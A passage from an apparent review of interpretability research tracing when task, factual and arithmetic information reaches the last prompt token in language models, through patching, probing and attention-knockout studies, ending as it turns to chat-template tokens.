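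Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which it may not condense into one state. Overwriting the colon's state could also delete information that the model needs. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) suggests that models may hold the intermediate results at the positions of the listed items. In three of the six models it examined, shifting a running count there changed the answer, but by only 0.20 to 0.52 of the shift. This worked at just one or two middle layers, and the evidence for the other three models was only correlational. If Gemma 3 also counts at the listed words, a vector inserted at the last colon comes too late, because the model has already processed those words without seeing any examples of counting.

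### Longer and mixed answers

Li and colleagues also tested tasks whose answers have several parts. For some operations on a whole list, one vector at the colon was enough to produce a correct multi-word answer. In other tasks, accuracy fell from one word to the next. It fell most steeply when each part needed a different operation, as in "upper, Greece, artists", which should give "lower, Athens, artistes". In this case, the hidden state at the colon restored only the first subtask.

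The later subtasks form at the commas in the answer. When the researchers inserted a state from the matching comma of a prompt with examples, the model often completed the next part correctly. The colon's state had almost no effect at the same place:

| Model | Next part correct, state from the colon | Next part correct, state from the matching comma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% |
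| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% |

Accuracy on any parts after that stayed below 2%, so each comma prepares only the next part. The comma's state also worked less well than a task vector does for a single task, and Li and colleagues think a later subtask may depend on the colon and the comma together. However, the colon's state does vary slightly with what comes later. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the vector for opposites differed slightly depending on whether the task stood alone or came first in a chain, even though the first answer was the same.

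### Why probes and patches give different maps

Part of the reason is that patching is a harder test to pass than probing. To see how far decodable and transferable information overlap in Gemma 3 27B, Li and colleagues also trained probes on the other four format tokens and tested them on the colon before the answer. The probes classified most tasks perfectly and reached 75% on operations such as reversing a list, where chance is about 6%. So the decodable signal is similar at all these positions, including the one with the transferable state.

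The researchers then reduced the colon's states to the 20 directions along which they varied most. The probes still worked almost perfectly for the simpler tasks but fell to 35% for the list operations. In those tasks, much of what a probe detects lies outside the main differences between task vectors. (A direction with little variation can still affect the output, so this doesn't show that the model ignores the signal.)

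The result of a patch also depends on where the state is inserted. When Li and colleagues moved the state from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer, it partly restored some tasks, although it had done little at its own position. In Qwen3, a vector from the colon before the answer could also restore tasks when inserted at several other format tokens. Those positions can therefore influence the answer if they receive the right state, so location alone doesn't explain why their own states fail.

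What the model has to predict at each position may explain the pattern. After "Q", the next token is always a colon, so the model can predict it without doing the task. Li and colleagues speculate that training favours preparing a task only when it is needed, because preparing it earlier would take up space in the residual stream. They tested simple tasks. They also changed one state in one layer at a time, so they could have missed a task held jointly by several positions.

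Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, tested such joint effects in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A probe identified the task with 100% accuracy from the last token of the final example. But when they replaced that token's state with the average state from another task, the model never switched tasks, at any of the 28 layers. This replacement left the other four examples and most tokens of the last one intact. They then replaced the states of all five examples' outputs at layer 8. In one pair of tasks, this made the model capitalise a word instead of repeating it in 94% of 50 trials. Replacing the states of the inputs had no effect.

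That was one of the best pairs. The average over all 56 pairs was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Transfer also failed between two versions of the capitalisation task that differed only in a full stop after the answer. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the outputs hold a template for the form of the answer rather than an abstract task. Despite the paper's title, the results do not contradict the task-vector experiments, because the single-position patches did not include the last prompt token.

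### Label words as collecting points

The answers in the examples seem to be more important sources for the last position than the format tokens that Li and colleagues tested. An early study, *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), examined this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using prompts that contained labelled texts, such as film reviews marked "Positive" or "Negative". It combined attention weights with gradients to estimate how much each connection mattered. The strongest connections ran from the text to its label in the early layers and from the labels to the last position in the later layers.

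An intervention supported the first half of this account. When the researchers prevented the labels from attending to the preceding text in the first five layers, the predictions changed considerably. Blocking the labels in the last five layers, or blocking random other words instead, had little effect. The evidence for the second half was a correlation between the attention each label received from the last position and the model's choice. The researchers also replaced the full examples with saved states from the label words, which made the models 1.8 times as fast with a small loss of performance.

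Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, worked out what the label positions hold in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, so the models could not rely on the labels' meanings. In the middle layers, about twenty heads write the class of each sentence into the state of the label that follows it, so that state holds both the label and the class.

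An example's class and its label reach the last position through different vectors. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt reverses the correct answer. In Qwen3-4B, patching only the value vectors at the labels in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of this effect. Replacing one sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the log-probability of the right label, relative to the wrong one, by 2.87, and the key vectors accounted for 2.35 of this drop. Using a different sentence of the same class changed this difference by only 0.08. The last position thus uses the keys to find examples of the query's class, and the values to copy their label.

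About ninety heads in the upper layers do this copying, but only if some label appears at least twice in the prompt. Otherwise they attend mostly to the attention sink at the first token. The model chose the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, compared with 96% with six examples per class. The labels may therefore hold the necessary information before the last position uses it.

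### How the examples influence one another

In a task such as naming capitals, every answer is different, so copying a label is not enough. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how Gemma-2 2B performs five such tasks. They began with the simplest set of attention connections, in which each example's output could attend to its own input, and the last position could attend to those outputs and to the query. For every other connection, they replaced the keys and values with ones from a prompt of random words.

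These routes preserved at least 85% of the model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on naming capitals and capitalising words. Adding connections between the inputs of different examples, or between their outputs, brought all five tasks to at least 90% with ten examples. The same routes worked in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions. Information moves between examples mostly in the lower half of the network, and the last position collects it in the middle and upper layers. The heads that produce function vectors collect much of this information.

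To find out what information moves along a route, Bakalova and colleagues replaced its keys and values with those from other prompts. Outputs from different examples of the same task worked just as well, so the last position was not using the particular words. Mismatched pairs such as "Canada" and "Beijing" usually made the model fail, which means the outputs pass on the relation between input and answer. But when the task was to name an athlete's sport, the examples only had to contain athletes and sports, even in the wrong combinations.

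The separators between inputs and outputs contributed almost nothing to these five tasks. Bakalova and colleagues left the separators in their random prompts, so they tested only whether these tokens carry information about the particular task. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models did much worse when the template tokens were missing from the examples. The two results may be compatible, because removing a separator also removes the sign that the prompt is a list of examples.

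They also found that the last position did not favour examples similar to the query. Gao and Gao found that it did when the labels were invented. The results probably differ because only examples of the query's class supply the right invented label, while any pair of a country and its capital demonstrates the same relation.

Exchange between examples matters most when some of them are ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is also "put", so this pair could demonstrate either the past tense or copying. With seven such verbs among ten examples, accuracy depended on which routes remained open:

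| Routes left open | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Within each example, then to the last position | 56% |
| The same, plus between neighbouring inputs and neighbouring outputs | 68% |
| The same, plus further routes between examples and through separators | 89.9% |
| All except those through separators | 85% |
| All | 95% |

On ordinary past-tense prompts, the simplest routes had been enough for 93%. Patching the outputs of the ambiguous verbs made little difference, which suggests that the clear examples were not correcting the ambiguous ones. When the researchers instead took the clear examples' keys and values from a prompt without ambiguous verbs, accuracy dropped sharply. The model had to process the clear examples together with ambiguous ones for the clear examples' information to prevail at the last position.

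Two studies using other methods describe similar stages. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) reports features in Gemma-1 2B that detect a completed task earlier in the prompt. These influence separate features that make the model carry out the task. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes small trained transformers in which early layers gather evidence from parts of the prompt, attention pools it into a task vector, and later layers apply that vector to new input.

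### The contribution of each example

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* measures how much each example adds to the function vector of a single prompt, mainly in Gemma-2 2B. To isolate example *i*, the researchers let the last token attend only to that example and the query, and recorded the resulting vector *vᵢ*. They then approximated the vector *v* of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

*v* ≈ Σᵢ *wᵢ* *vᵢ*

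Each weight *wᵢ* corresponds to a position in the list, such as the third example, and is the same for many prompts. Even with these shared weights, the sum was very close to the real vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. It also had most of the real vector's effect when inserted into a prompt without examples. The examples' contributions therefore add up almost linearly, at least within the heads that produce function vectors.

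These heads normally attend most to the latest examples. In prompts with ambiguous verbs, they also favoured the clear examples. When three of ten examples were clear, those three received 61% of the attention given to examples in the unmodified model. When the examples could not attend to one another, the three received 32%, roughly their share of the list.

The exchange between examples could improve the function vector in two ways, by changing which examples the last token attends to or by changing what it copies from them. The researchers separated the two by combining queries and keys from one run with values from another. Let *F*(*a*, *b*) be the accuracy that the resulting vector produces, where *a* refers to queries and keys, *b* refers to values, and 1 or 0 means that the examples could or could not attend to one another. The contribution of the queries and keys is

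*φ* = ½ [*F*(1, 0) − *F*(0, 0)] + ½ [*F*(1, 1) − *F*(0, 1)]

Suppose the accuracies are *F*(0, 0) = 0.40, *F*(1, 0) = 0.60, *F*(0, 1) = 0.45 and *F*(1, 1) = 0.70. Then *φ*, the contribution of the queries and keys, is ½ (0.20 + 0.25) = 0.225 of the total gain of 0.30, and the values account for the other 0.075. In the real experiments, queries and keys also usually contributed more than values, and changes in the values sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. This may explain the sharp drop in Bakalova and colleagues' patching test, because clear examples from a prompt without ambiguity would lack the keys that attract the extra attention.

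### Heads that work in stages

For abstract rules, researchers have traced the process to groups of attention heads. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B two examples of three words each, followed by an incomplete third example. In some prompts, the last word of each example repeated the first (the ABA rule), and in others it repeated the second (ABB). The words were random, so the model could not rely on their meanings. It answered correctly 95% of the time.

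To separate a word's role from the word itself, the researchers paired examples such as "cup, dog, cup" and "dog, cup, cup", in which the third word is the same but repeats the first word in one and the second in the other. The incomplete examples also swapped the first two words, with "pen, hat" in one prompt and "hat, pen" in the other, so the correct answer to both was "pen". A patch would change the answer to "hat" if it transferred the rule, but not if it transferred only words.

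The patches revealed three stages:

- In the early layers, heads at the third word of each example register which earlier word it repeats.
- In the middle layers, heads at the last position attend to those third words and predict the role of the missing word.
- In the later layers, other heads at the last position find the word in the incomplete example that has this role and copy it.

Disabling the leading heads of any stage quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. The heads in the middle stage are largely the ones that produce function vectors (heads' scores for the two roles had a correlation of 0.82). The outputs of the first two stages also contained some information about the particular words, so role and word are not perfectly separated.

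In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) followed these stages as the number of examples grew. Gemma 2 2B applied the ABA rule correctly in 17% of cases after one example and 99% after ten. Mostly the same heads were involved throughout, but their effects grew up to eightfold. Inserting their outputs from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. In a prompt without examples, inserting the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 heads was enough to raise accuracy from 1% to 56%.

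In these tests, both prompts asked about the same words, so the heads of the last stage could have supplied part of the answer directly. Wessel therefore also patched only the middle stage, using a prompt with entirely different words. In Llama 3.1 8B, different words worked as well as the same words, with 83% accuracy on the ABA rule after one example in both cases. The effect with different words was only about two-thirds as large in Gemma and about half as large in Qwen3 4B. Wessel concludes that the examples mainly strengthen the input to a mechanism already in the weights.

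The off-by-one sums that Ye and colleagues studied show a similar order. At the equals sign in "1+1=3", Gemma-2 9B computes the usual answer, 2. At the following "3", heads that attend back to the equals sign appear to register the discrepancy. The six heads whose removal restored ordinary addition then move this information from the answers to the last equals sign. Each contributes only part of the extra 1. For example, one raises the score of the next digit, and another raises the scores of all larger digits. Finally, heads in the last two layers seem to combine the results.

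In Llama 2 7B, the corresponding heads are in layers 29 to 31 of 32, whereas Todd and colleagues found the heads behind function vectors before layer 20. Ye and colleagues suggest that the late heads act when a task has a second step, which here can begin only after the model has computed the ordinary sum. A search of the middle layers at the last position could therefore find the addition but miss the instruction to add 1.

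## When do the facts and numbers of a question reach the last token?

When Hendel and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the last arrow with a task vector, the later layers still had to get the word "Corn" from its own position. The task and the content it applies to can therefore reach the last prompt token separately. Researchers have measured when the content arrives in factual questions, in questions about a text and, most precisely, in arithmetic.

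### Facts about a named subject

The oldest of these experiments concern facts that a model learned in training. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied how GPT-2 XL continues prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They used causal tracing, which is patching with random noise on the subject, and measured the effect of restoring each clean state:

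effect = *P*(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − *P*(Seattle | noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, after layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. States at the last prompt token also had strong effects in the final layers, as they do in any patching map. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

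The exact layer deserves some caution, because Zhang and Nanda found a much weaker peak when they swapped names instead of adding noise. The two positions have held up better. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found both in four newer models, including LLaDA and Dream, which learn to fill in masked words using the text on either side. It is less clear which component recalls the facts. The same study found that MLPs dominated at the subject's last token in all four models, but *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contributed more than MLPs in models based on Qwen.

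Geva and colleagues used attention knockout in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to find when information moves between these two positions. They blocked the last position's attention to the subject and, separately, to the other words in the prompt, which express the relation, such as "is owned by". Blocking the relation words lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers than the effect of blocking the subject, so the relation reaches the last position first. The order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence.

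By the time the last position draws information from the subject, the hidden state at the subject's last token already encodes many related concepts. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to this state and looked at the 50 top-scoring tokens, which for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share of these tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at this position reduced the share by about 88% on average, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

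The model must then select one of the subject's many associations at the last position. In 68.2% of the prompts, the attention output there ranked the model's eventual answer first in at least one layer. That answer's average rank in the subject's own state was about 1,000 at the same point, so the attention heads were not merely copying the top candidate. MLP outputs at the last position ranked the answer first in only 31.3% of prompts.

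These figures cover only questions the models answered correctly. Applying the unembedding to middle layers gives only a rough reading of a hidden state. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) also argues that a model may have several routes to one fact.

### Details from a text

When the facts are in the prompt, experimenters can change them independently of the question. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) built 15 sets of retrieval tasks, ranging from questions about stories to translation and code. They tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt applies a request *R* to a context *C*, and the right answer is *R*(*C*).

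Suppose the first prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city. The second tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the character's name. Variengien and Winsor saved the last token's state from a prompt like the first and inserted it at the same layer in the run on a prompt like the second. In Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, the result depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Answer after the patch | In the example |
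|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Second request, second story: *R*₂(*C*₂) | Bob |
| 15 to 16 | First request, second story: *R*₁(*C*₂) | Paris |
| After 27 | First request, first story: *R*₁(*C*₁) | Valencia |

The answer "Paris" is revealing because it appears in neither the first prompt's story nor the second prompt's correct reply. The state at layer 15 must have contained the request for a city but not yet a city's name. Later layers then retrieved the city from the story available to them. The state contained the finished answer only towards the end of the network.

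The inserted request took effect abruptly. Patching after layer 14 never produced the mixed answer, but patching after layer 15 produced it as reliably as the model answers ordinary questions. Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model works out the request over several layers at the question's tokens, and that attention then moves the result to the last position.

Variengien and Winsor found the same result in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task they tested. In these, the mixed answer reached at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to a correct answer. In Llama 2 70B, the patch worked best at layers 39 to 43 of 80. It also worked when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after, so the state does not depend on that order. The main exception was continuing a repeated pattern, where the patch often failed in large models. Variengien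 and Winsor think this task is so simple that large models process the request and fetch the answer in the same layers.

A patch can make a model perform a computation that it normally wouldn't. To check for this, Variengien and Winsor wrote prompts that naturally combined the first request with the second context. In Pythia-2.8B, the late components' attention patterns and direct effects on the output differed by less than 12% between the natural and patched runs. But the heads that retrieved the answer varied from prompt to prompt, and some contributed only when the city had a particular name, such as "Cusco". The division between request and retrieval therefore holds at the level of layers, but not of individual heads.

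They also tested whether an inserted request could override misleading text. They added repeated Russian sentences naming a different city to the stories, which lowered Pythia-12B's accuracy to 15.5%. Inserting the last token's state from a clean prompt with the same question raised it to 97.5%. The late layers used the inserted request even though they could still attend to the distracting text. All these tasks require a single detail as a one-token answer, so they don't show how a model handles a request with several conditions.

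### Numbers in a sum

In a sum such as 42 + 20 − 15, the model could add the first two numbers at the position of "20" and pass on only the result, or it could move all three numbers to the last position and do the whole calculation there. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the information exchange between positions a model can do without. The main model was the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, and the numbers ranged from 0 to 100, each a single token.

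They removed possible exchanges in three steps:

1. They made every token wait. After the first layers, they replaced each token's state with its average over many sums that had the same token in that place and the same operators, but random other numbers. They call this context-aware mean ablation.
2. In the layers after the wait, they let only the last token attend to the rest of the prompt. Every other token could attend only to itself and the start marker.
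3. They limited the last token's access to a few layers. After those, it too could attend only to itself and the start marker.

With a wait of 15 layers, the replacement state in the first step is

*h̃*(15, *t*) = average of *h*(15, *t*) over sums with the same token at *t* and the same operators

In the example, the state at "20" becomes an average over sums of the form A + 20 − C. It still contains the number 20 and its place as the second term, but nothing about 42. If the model had already computed 62 there, the averaging would erase it. Because the operators stay fixed, the averages also preserve the operations to perform. The experiment therefore measures when information about the numbers passes between tokens, but not when the model determines whether to add or subtract.

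Mamidanna and colleagues measured faithfulness, which is the reduced model's accuracy on problems that the full model solves. For A + B + C, it stayed high for waits of up to 15 layers and collapsed at 16. Restricting the other tokens in the second step caused no further loss. In the third step, two layers of access were enough for a faithfulness of 0.995. The last token then works alone for the remaining 15 layers. (The paper once gives the wait as 14 layers, apparently because it counts layers from 0. The 15 layers of waiting are layers 0 to 14, and the transfer follows in layers 15 and 16.)

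The same arrangement worked less well for some other problems:

| Problem | Llama-3-8B: full accuracy | Faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: full accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| A + B − C | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.974 |
| A − B + C | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| A − B − C | 0.748 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| A + B | 0.962 | 0.854 | 0.953 | 0.771 |
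| A − B | 0.899 | 0.987 | 0.518 | 0.889 |
| A × B | 0.937 | 0.710 | 0.737 | 0.503 |
| A ÷ B | 0.966 | 0.887 | 0.814 | 0.779 |

The low value for A − B + C in Llama-3-8B means little, since the full model usually gets these problems wrong too. Multiplication is a real exception. Llama-3-8B solves almost 94% of the products, but the reduced model gets more than a quarter of those solved problems wrong. The lower scores for A + B probably come from the format, because the two-number prompts had no spaces. When Mamidanna and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the prompt "The sum of A and B is", faithfulness was 1.000.

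The reduced model solved almost none of the problems when the numbers appeared in a short story about cookies or in a line of Python code, while the full model solved more than 99% of them. The reduced model evidently lacks something that the full model uses to process the text, such as early transfer of information between words. Two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, also needed more communication. They could wait only 9 layers and needed 7 or 8 layers of transfer, and their faithfulness was still only 0.44 to 0.79.

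The reduced model shows what is sufficient. To test what the full Llama-3-8B depends on, Mamidanna and colleagues blocked the last token's attention in one layer at a time to every other token except the start marker, which often acts as an attention sink. Blocking layer 15 seriously hurt performance on every type of problem, and blocking layer 16 hurt performance on all but two. Layer 13 also mattered for A − B + C and A − B − C, although the reduced model solved A − B − C without transferring any numbers there. The full model may use that layer for something the reduced model handles differently.

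Only a few heads carry the numbers. Layers 15 and 16 have 64 heads in total, and the reduced model kept 95.5% accuracy on A + B + C after the researchers removed 59 of them. Three of the remaining five each attend mainly to a different number in the sum.

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used the unembedding to look for the numbers at the last position. The first number was the top-ranked token after attention in some layer in 49% of cases, and the second in 45%. Neither was ever top-ranked after an MLP, so attention seems to bring them in. The results for individual heads suggest that Llama-3-8B needs to attend to both numbers, although the paper suggests that a model may need to attend to only one. When only three heads were left, removing the one that attends to the second number cut accuracy from 64.5% to 8.5%. The unembedding probably misses many numbers because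 the state represents them in another form.

### A second test of the transfer layers

Yan confirmed the timing in Llama-3-8B with ordinary patching. In Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, the prompts asked for the sum of two numbers below 1,000, and the model gave the result as a single token. Yan took states from one sum and inserted them into another, either at the last position alone or at all the others:

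| Layer of the patch, counted from 1 | Other sum's result after patching the last position | After patching all other positions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | 0% | about 99% |
| 17 and later | 100% | about 0% |

Yan also switched off attention entirely from a chosen layer onwards. Accuracy was about 0% when this began at layer 17 and at least 99.9% when it began at layer 18. The last necessary attention step is therefore in layer 17, which is layer 16 in Mamidanna and colleagues' numbering. (Yan's text puts the boundary one layer earlier in places, but the accuracies are clear.)

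After that, the last position holds enough information to produce the sum, and editing the hidden state there can change the sum's digits. To turn 423 into 453, Yan subtracted a direction for a tens digit of 2 from the state and added one for a tens digit of 5. A direction learned from sums that shared a hundreds digit usually failed on sums with a different hundreds digit, but it worked much better after a rotation that Yan estimated from the data.

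Some intermediate steps may happen after the transfer. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) looked for partial results in Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers. In 63.6% of 4,401 problems with several operations, the partial result became the top-ranked token between layers 16 and 27, always after an MLP. This would fit a calculation that proceeds in steps once the numbers are together, but it doesn't prove that the model used the partial result for the next step.

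### Weekdays and months

In the weekday questions of *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the number reaches the last position of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15, about three layers before the answer appears there. The researchers could therefore transfer the number between prompts at layer 15 without also transferring the answer. For example, they took the last token's state from a question about two days after Monday and inserted it into "five days after Thursday". In 81% of such trials, the model combined the inserted number with the second prompt's day, which in this example would give "Saturday", two days after Thursday.

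The last position cannot yet have held a finished answer at that layer, or the patch would have produced "Wednesday", the answer to the first question. The model is also unlikely to compute the answer at an earlier token and then copy it to the end, because the new number had an effect only from the last position onwards.

The weekday was harder to isolate because the number is already at the last position when the weekday arrives, so replacing the whole state changes both. The researchers used distributed alignment search to learn a small set of directions for each piece of information, and replaced only those. Just before the MLP of layer 18, they could change either the number or the weekday, month or hour with more than 95% accuracy. Just after it, this no longer worked cleanly, and accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. From there on, they could change the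 answer instead. A single MLP thus seems to combine the two inputs.

That MLP outputs a plain sum. For "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into "February". When the researchers transferred the relevant part of the state from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never named a month. For month questions that the model had answered wrongly, the transferred state still produced the correct sum in 63% of trials. Many errors must therefore arise after the addition, when the model converts the sum into a month.

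The researchers identified 28 neurons in layer 18's MLP, about 0.2% of the total, that do much of the adding. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero instead left accuracy at 86%. These detailed results come from one model, and the questions only involve counting forwards.

### Word problems

The order is similar for longer problems in a larger model. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) studied the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B on 1,200 school problems that it answered correctly without written reasoning. They trained probes on the hidden state at a fixed marker that the answer format places directly before the final number. This marker comes slightly after the end of the question, but the model predicts the number from it, just as it predicts the answer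 to a short sum from the last prompt token.

At layer 22, a probe's accuracy at identifying the people and objects in the story fell from 0.78 to 0.53 (chance level). The problem's numbers became decodable at layer 40, where accuracy jumped from chance to 0.77. Accuracy for the answer was still at chance there and reached 0.93 only at the last layer. The numbers therefore reached the last token halfway through the network, as they did in the sums that Llama-3-8B solved.

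Between these changes, at layer 36, the states for different kinds of problem moved further apart, while those for the same problem with different numbers stayed similar. Qu and Gomes suspected that the model was selecting the operations here. Because a plan can take many equivalent forms, no probe could confirm this, so they used patching. They took pairs of problems that differed by one operation and gave both the same written solution, which was complete for the simpler problem but lacked a step for the harder one. They replaced the state at the end of the solution in the harder problem with the corresponding state from the simpler one. On a scale where 1 is full transfer, the effect was 0.08 at layer 30 and 0.88 at layer 36, where the patch made the model ready to give its answer instead of adding the missing step.

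The plan seems to be in place shortly before the numbers arrive, much as the request precedes the detail from a story and the relation precedes the subject. But the evidence for the plan comes from a position at the end of written reasoning, so the two timings do not describe a single run. Qu and Gomes also traced errors caused by irrelevant clauses to the planning stage, where adjusting the strength of certain heads corrected about half of the errors.

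### Questions that need two facts

To complete the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has to identify John Lennon as the performer and then Yoko Ono as his spouse. Unlike the partial results of a sum, the intermediate name often appears in the hidden state of a token before the last one.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for both names with a method called Patchscopes. They took a hidden state from the question and inserted it into a separate prompt that lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". The model then continued with a description of whatever the inserted state contained. They ruled out questions that the model could answer without the song title or without the word "performer", since these might not require the intermediate name. The table shows how often they found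 each name in correctly answered questions, and the average layer at which it first appeared:

| Model | Layers | "John Lennon" at "Imagine" | "John Lennon" at the last token | "Yoko Ono" at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
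| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

The intermediate name appeared at the end of the first step well before the answer appeared at the last token. Biran and colleagues used knockout, Patchscopes and the unembedding together, and detected information passing between the two positions in 78 to 97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

It is less certain that the last token receives the intermediate name and then looks up the spouse. In the three LLaMA models in the table, the intermediate name first became readable at the last token slightly later, on average, than the answer did. These averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't establish the order within any one question. But they leave open the possibility that part of the second step happens before the information reaches the last token.

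If the first result forms too late, the model may already have passed the layers that could supply the second fact. Biran and colleagues tested this idea on questions that a model answered wrongly although it could give each fact separately. They copied a state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, so that the model could process it through more layers. For 32 to 66% of these questions, depending on the model and position, at least one choice of layers led to the right answer. This is an upper limit because they tried many pairs of layers for each question, and the right pair isn't known in advance. In the model examined in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the intermediate result is prominent at the first relation's position by layer 5, and the final answer starts to become more prominent at the second relation's position after that.

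Mamidanna and colleagues see a contradiction between these results and their own, in which A + B + C did not require a partial sum at an earlier token, but the experiments test different things. Patchscopes shows that a state contains a name, while the waiting experiment shows that the model can add correctly when the earlier tokens contain no partial sum. A model might also handle the tasks differently because an early result is more useful in one of them. At "Imagine", identifying the performer may help predict the next words in ordinary text, whereas after "42 + 20" the next token is often another operator or an equals sign. Mamidanna and colleagues suspect that training on next-token prediction discourages calculations that the current position does not need, much as Li and colleagues suggested for tasks.

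The order of the steps becomes harder to see in longer chains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions that need two, three or four facts. In Llama 3 8B, these are the average layers at which the first intermediate name appeared at the subject and the final answer at the last token:

| Facts needed | First intermediate name, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
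|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

In chains of four facts, the answer became readable before the first of the names it supposedly depends on. Liu and colleagues conclude that models do not always work through a chain step by step. They propose that early layers recall many likely answers at once, including some for later steps, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them.

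An early guess could also explain part of the result. If a question ends by asking for a country's official language, "English" is a likely answer whatever comes before. Liu and colleagues selected questions that the model answered correctly both as a whole and one fact at a time, which does not rule out such guesses. They liken the early signal to intuition and found that it had a stronger effect in the weaker model and on longer chains. An answer readable at layer 4 may therefore be only a candidate, which the model still has to confirm using the rest of the question.

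## What do the tokens between a user's request and the reply carry?

In most of the experiments so far, the last prompt token was an arrow, a colon or an equals sign. In a chatbot conversation, it belongs to the chat template, the fixed tokens that mark whose turn it is. These tokens are the same whatever the user asks, but their hidden states can carry information about the request and about whether the model is about to refuse it.

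### What a chat template looks like

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that the software joins the messages of a conversation into one sequence and adds control tokens that show who is speaking. The format differs even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model, but Mistral's template encloses each user message in a pair of tags, while Zephyr's puts the speaker's role before every message.

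Suppose a user asks Llama 3.1 "What is the capital of France?" In the format that Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation gives, the prompt ends like this:

| Token | Function |
|---|---|
| ? | Last token of the request |
| End-of-turn marker | Ends the user's message |
| Header-opening marker | Introduces the name of a role |
| assistant | Names the role that speaks next |
| Header-closing marker | Ends the name of the role |
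| Blank line | Separates the header from the reply |

The last four tokens are the assistant header. Hugging Face warns that without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Llama 2 has no such header. Its template only ends the user's message with a closing tag, so the last prompt token is the last piece of that tag.

The five template tokens come after the request, so they can collect information from any part of it. They are the same in every prompt, like the fixed format tokens in Li and colleagues' prompts, so any difference in their hidden states between two prompts must come from the surrounding text.

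The question mark that ends the request and the blank line that ends the template can both attend to the whole request. At the question mark, though, the model has to predict the end-of-turn marker, while at the blank line it has to predict the first word of the reply, such as "The" or "Sorry". Training on conversations therefore encourages the model to prepare the reply at the end of the template. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (2025) argues that chat models' safety decisions rely too heavily on the information gathered in the template.

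### Harmfulness and refusal at different positions

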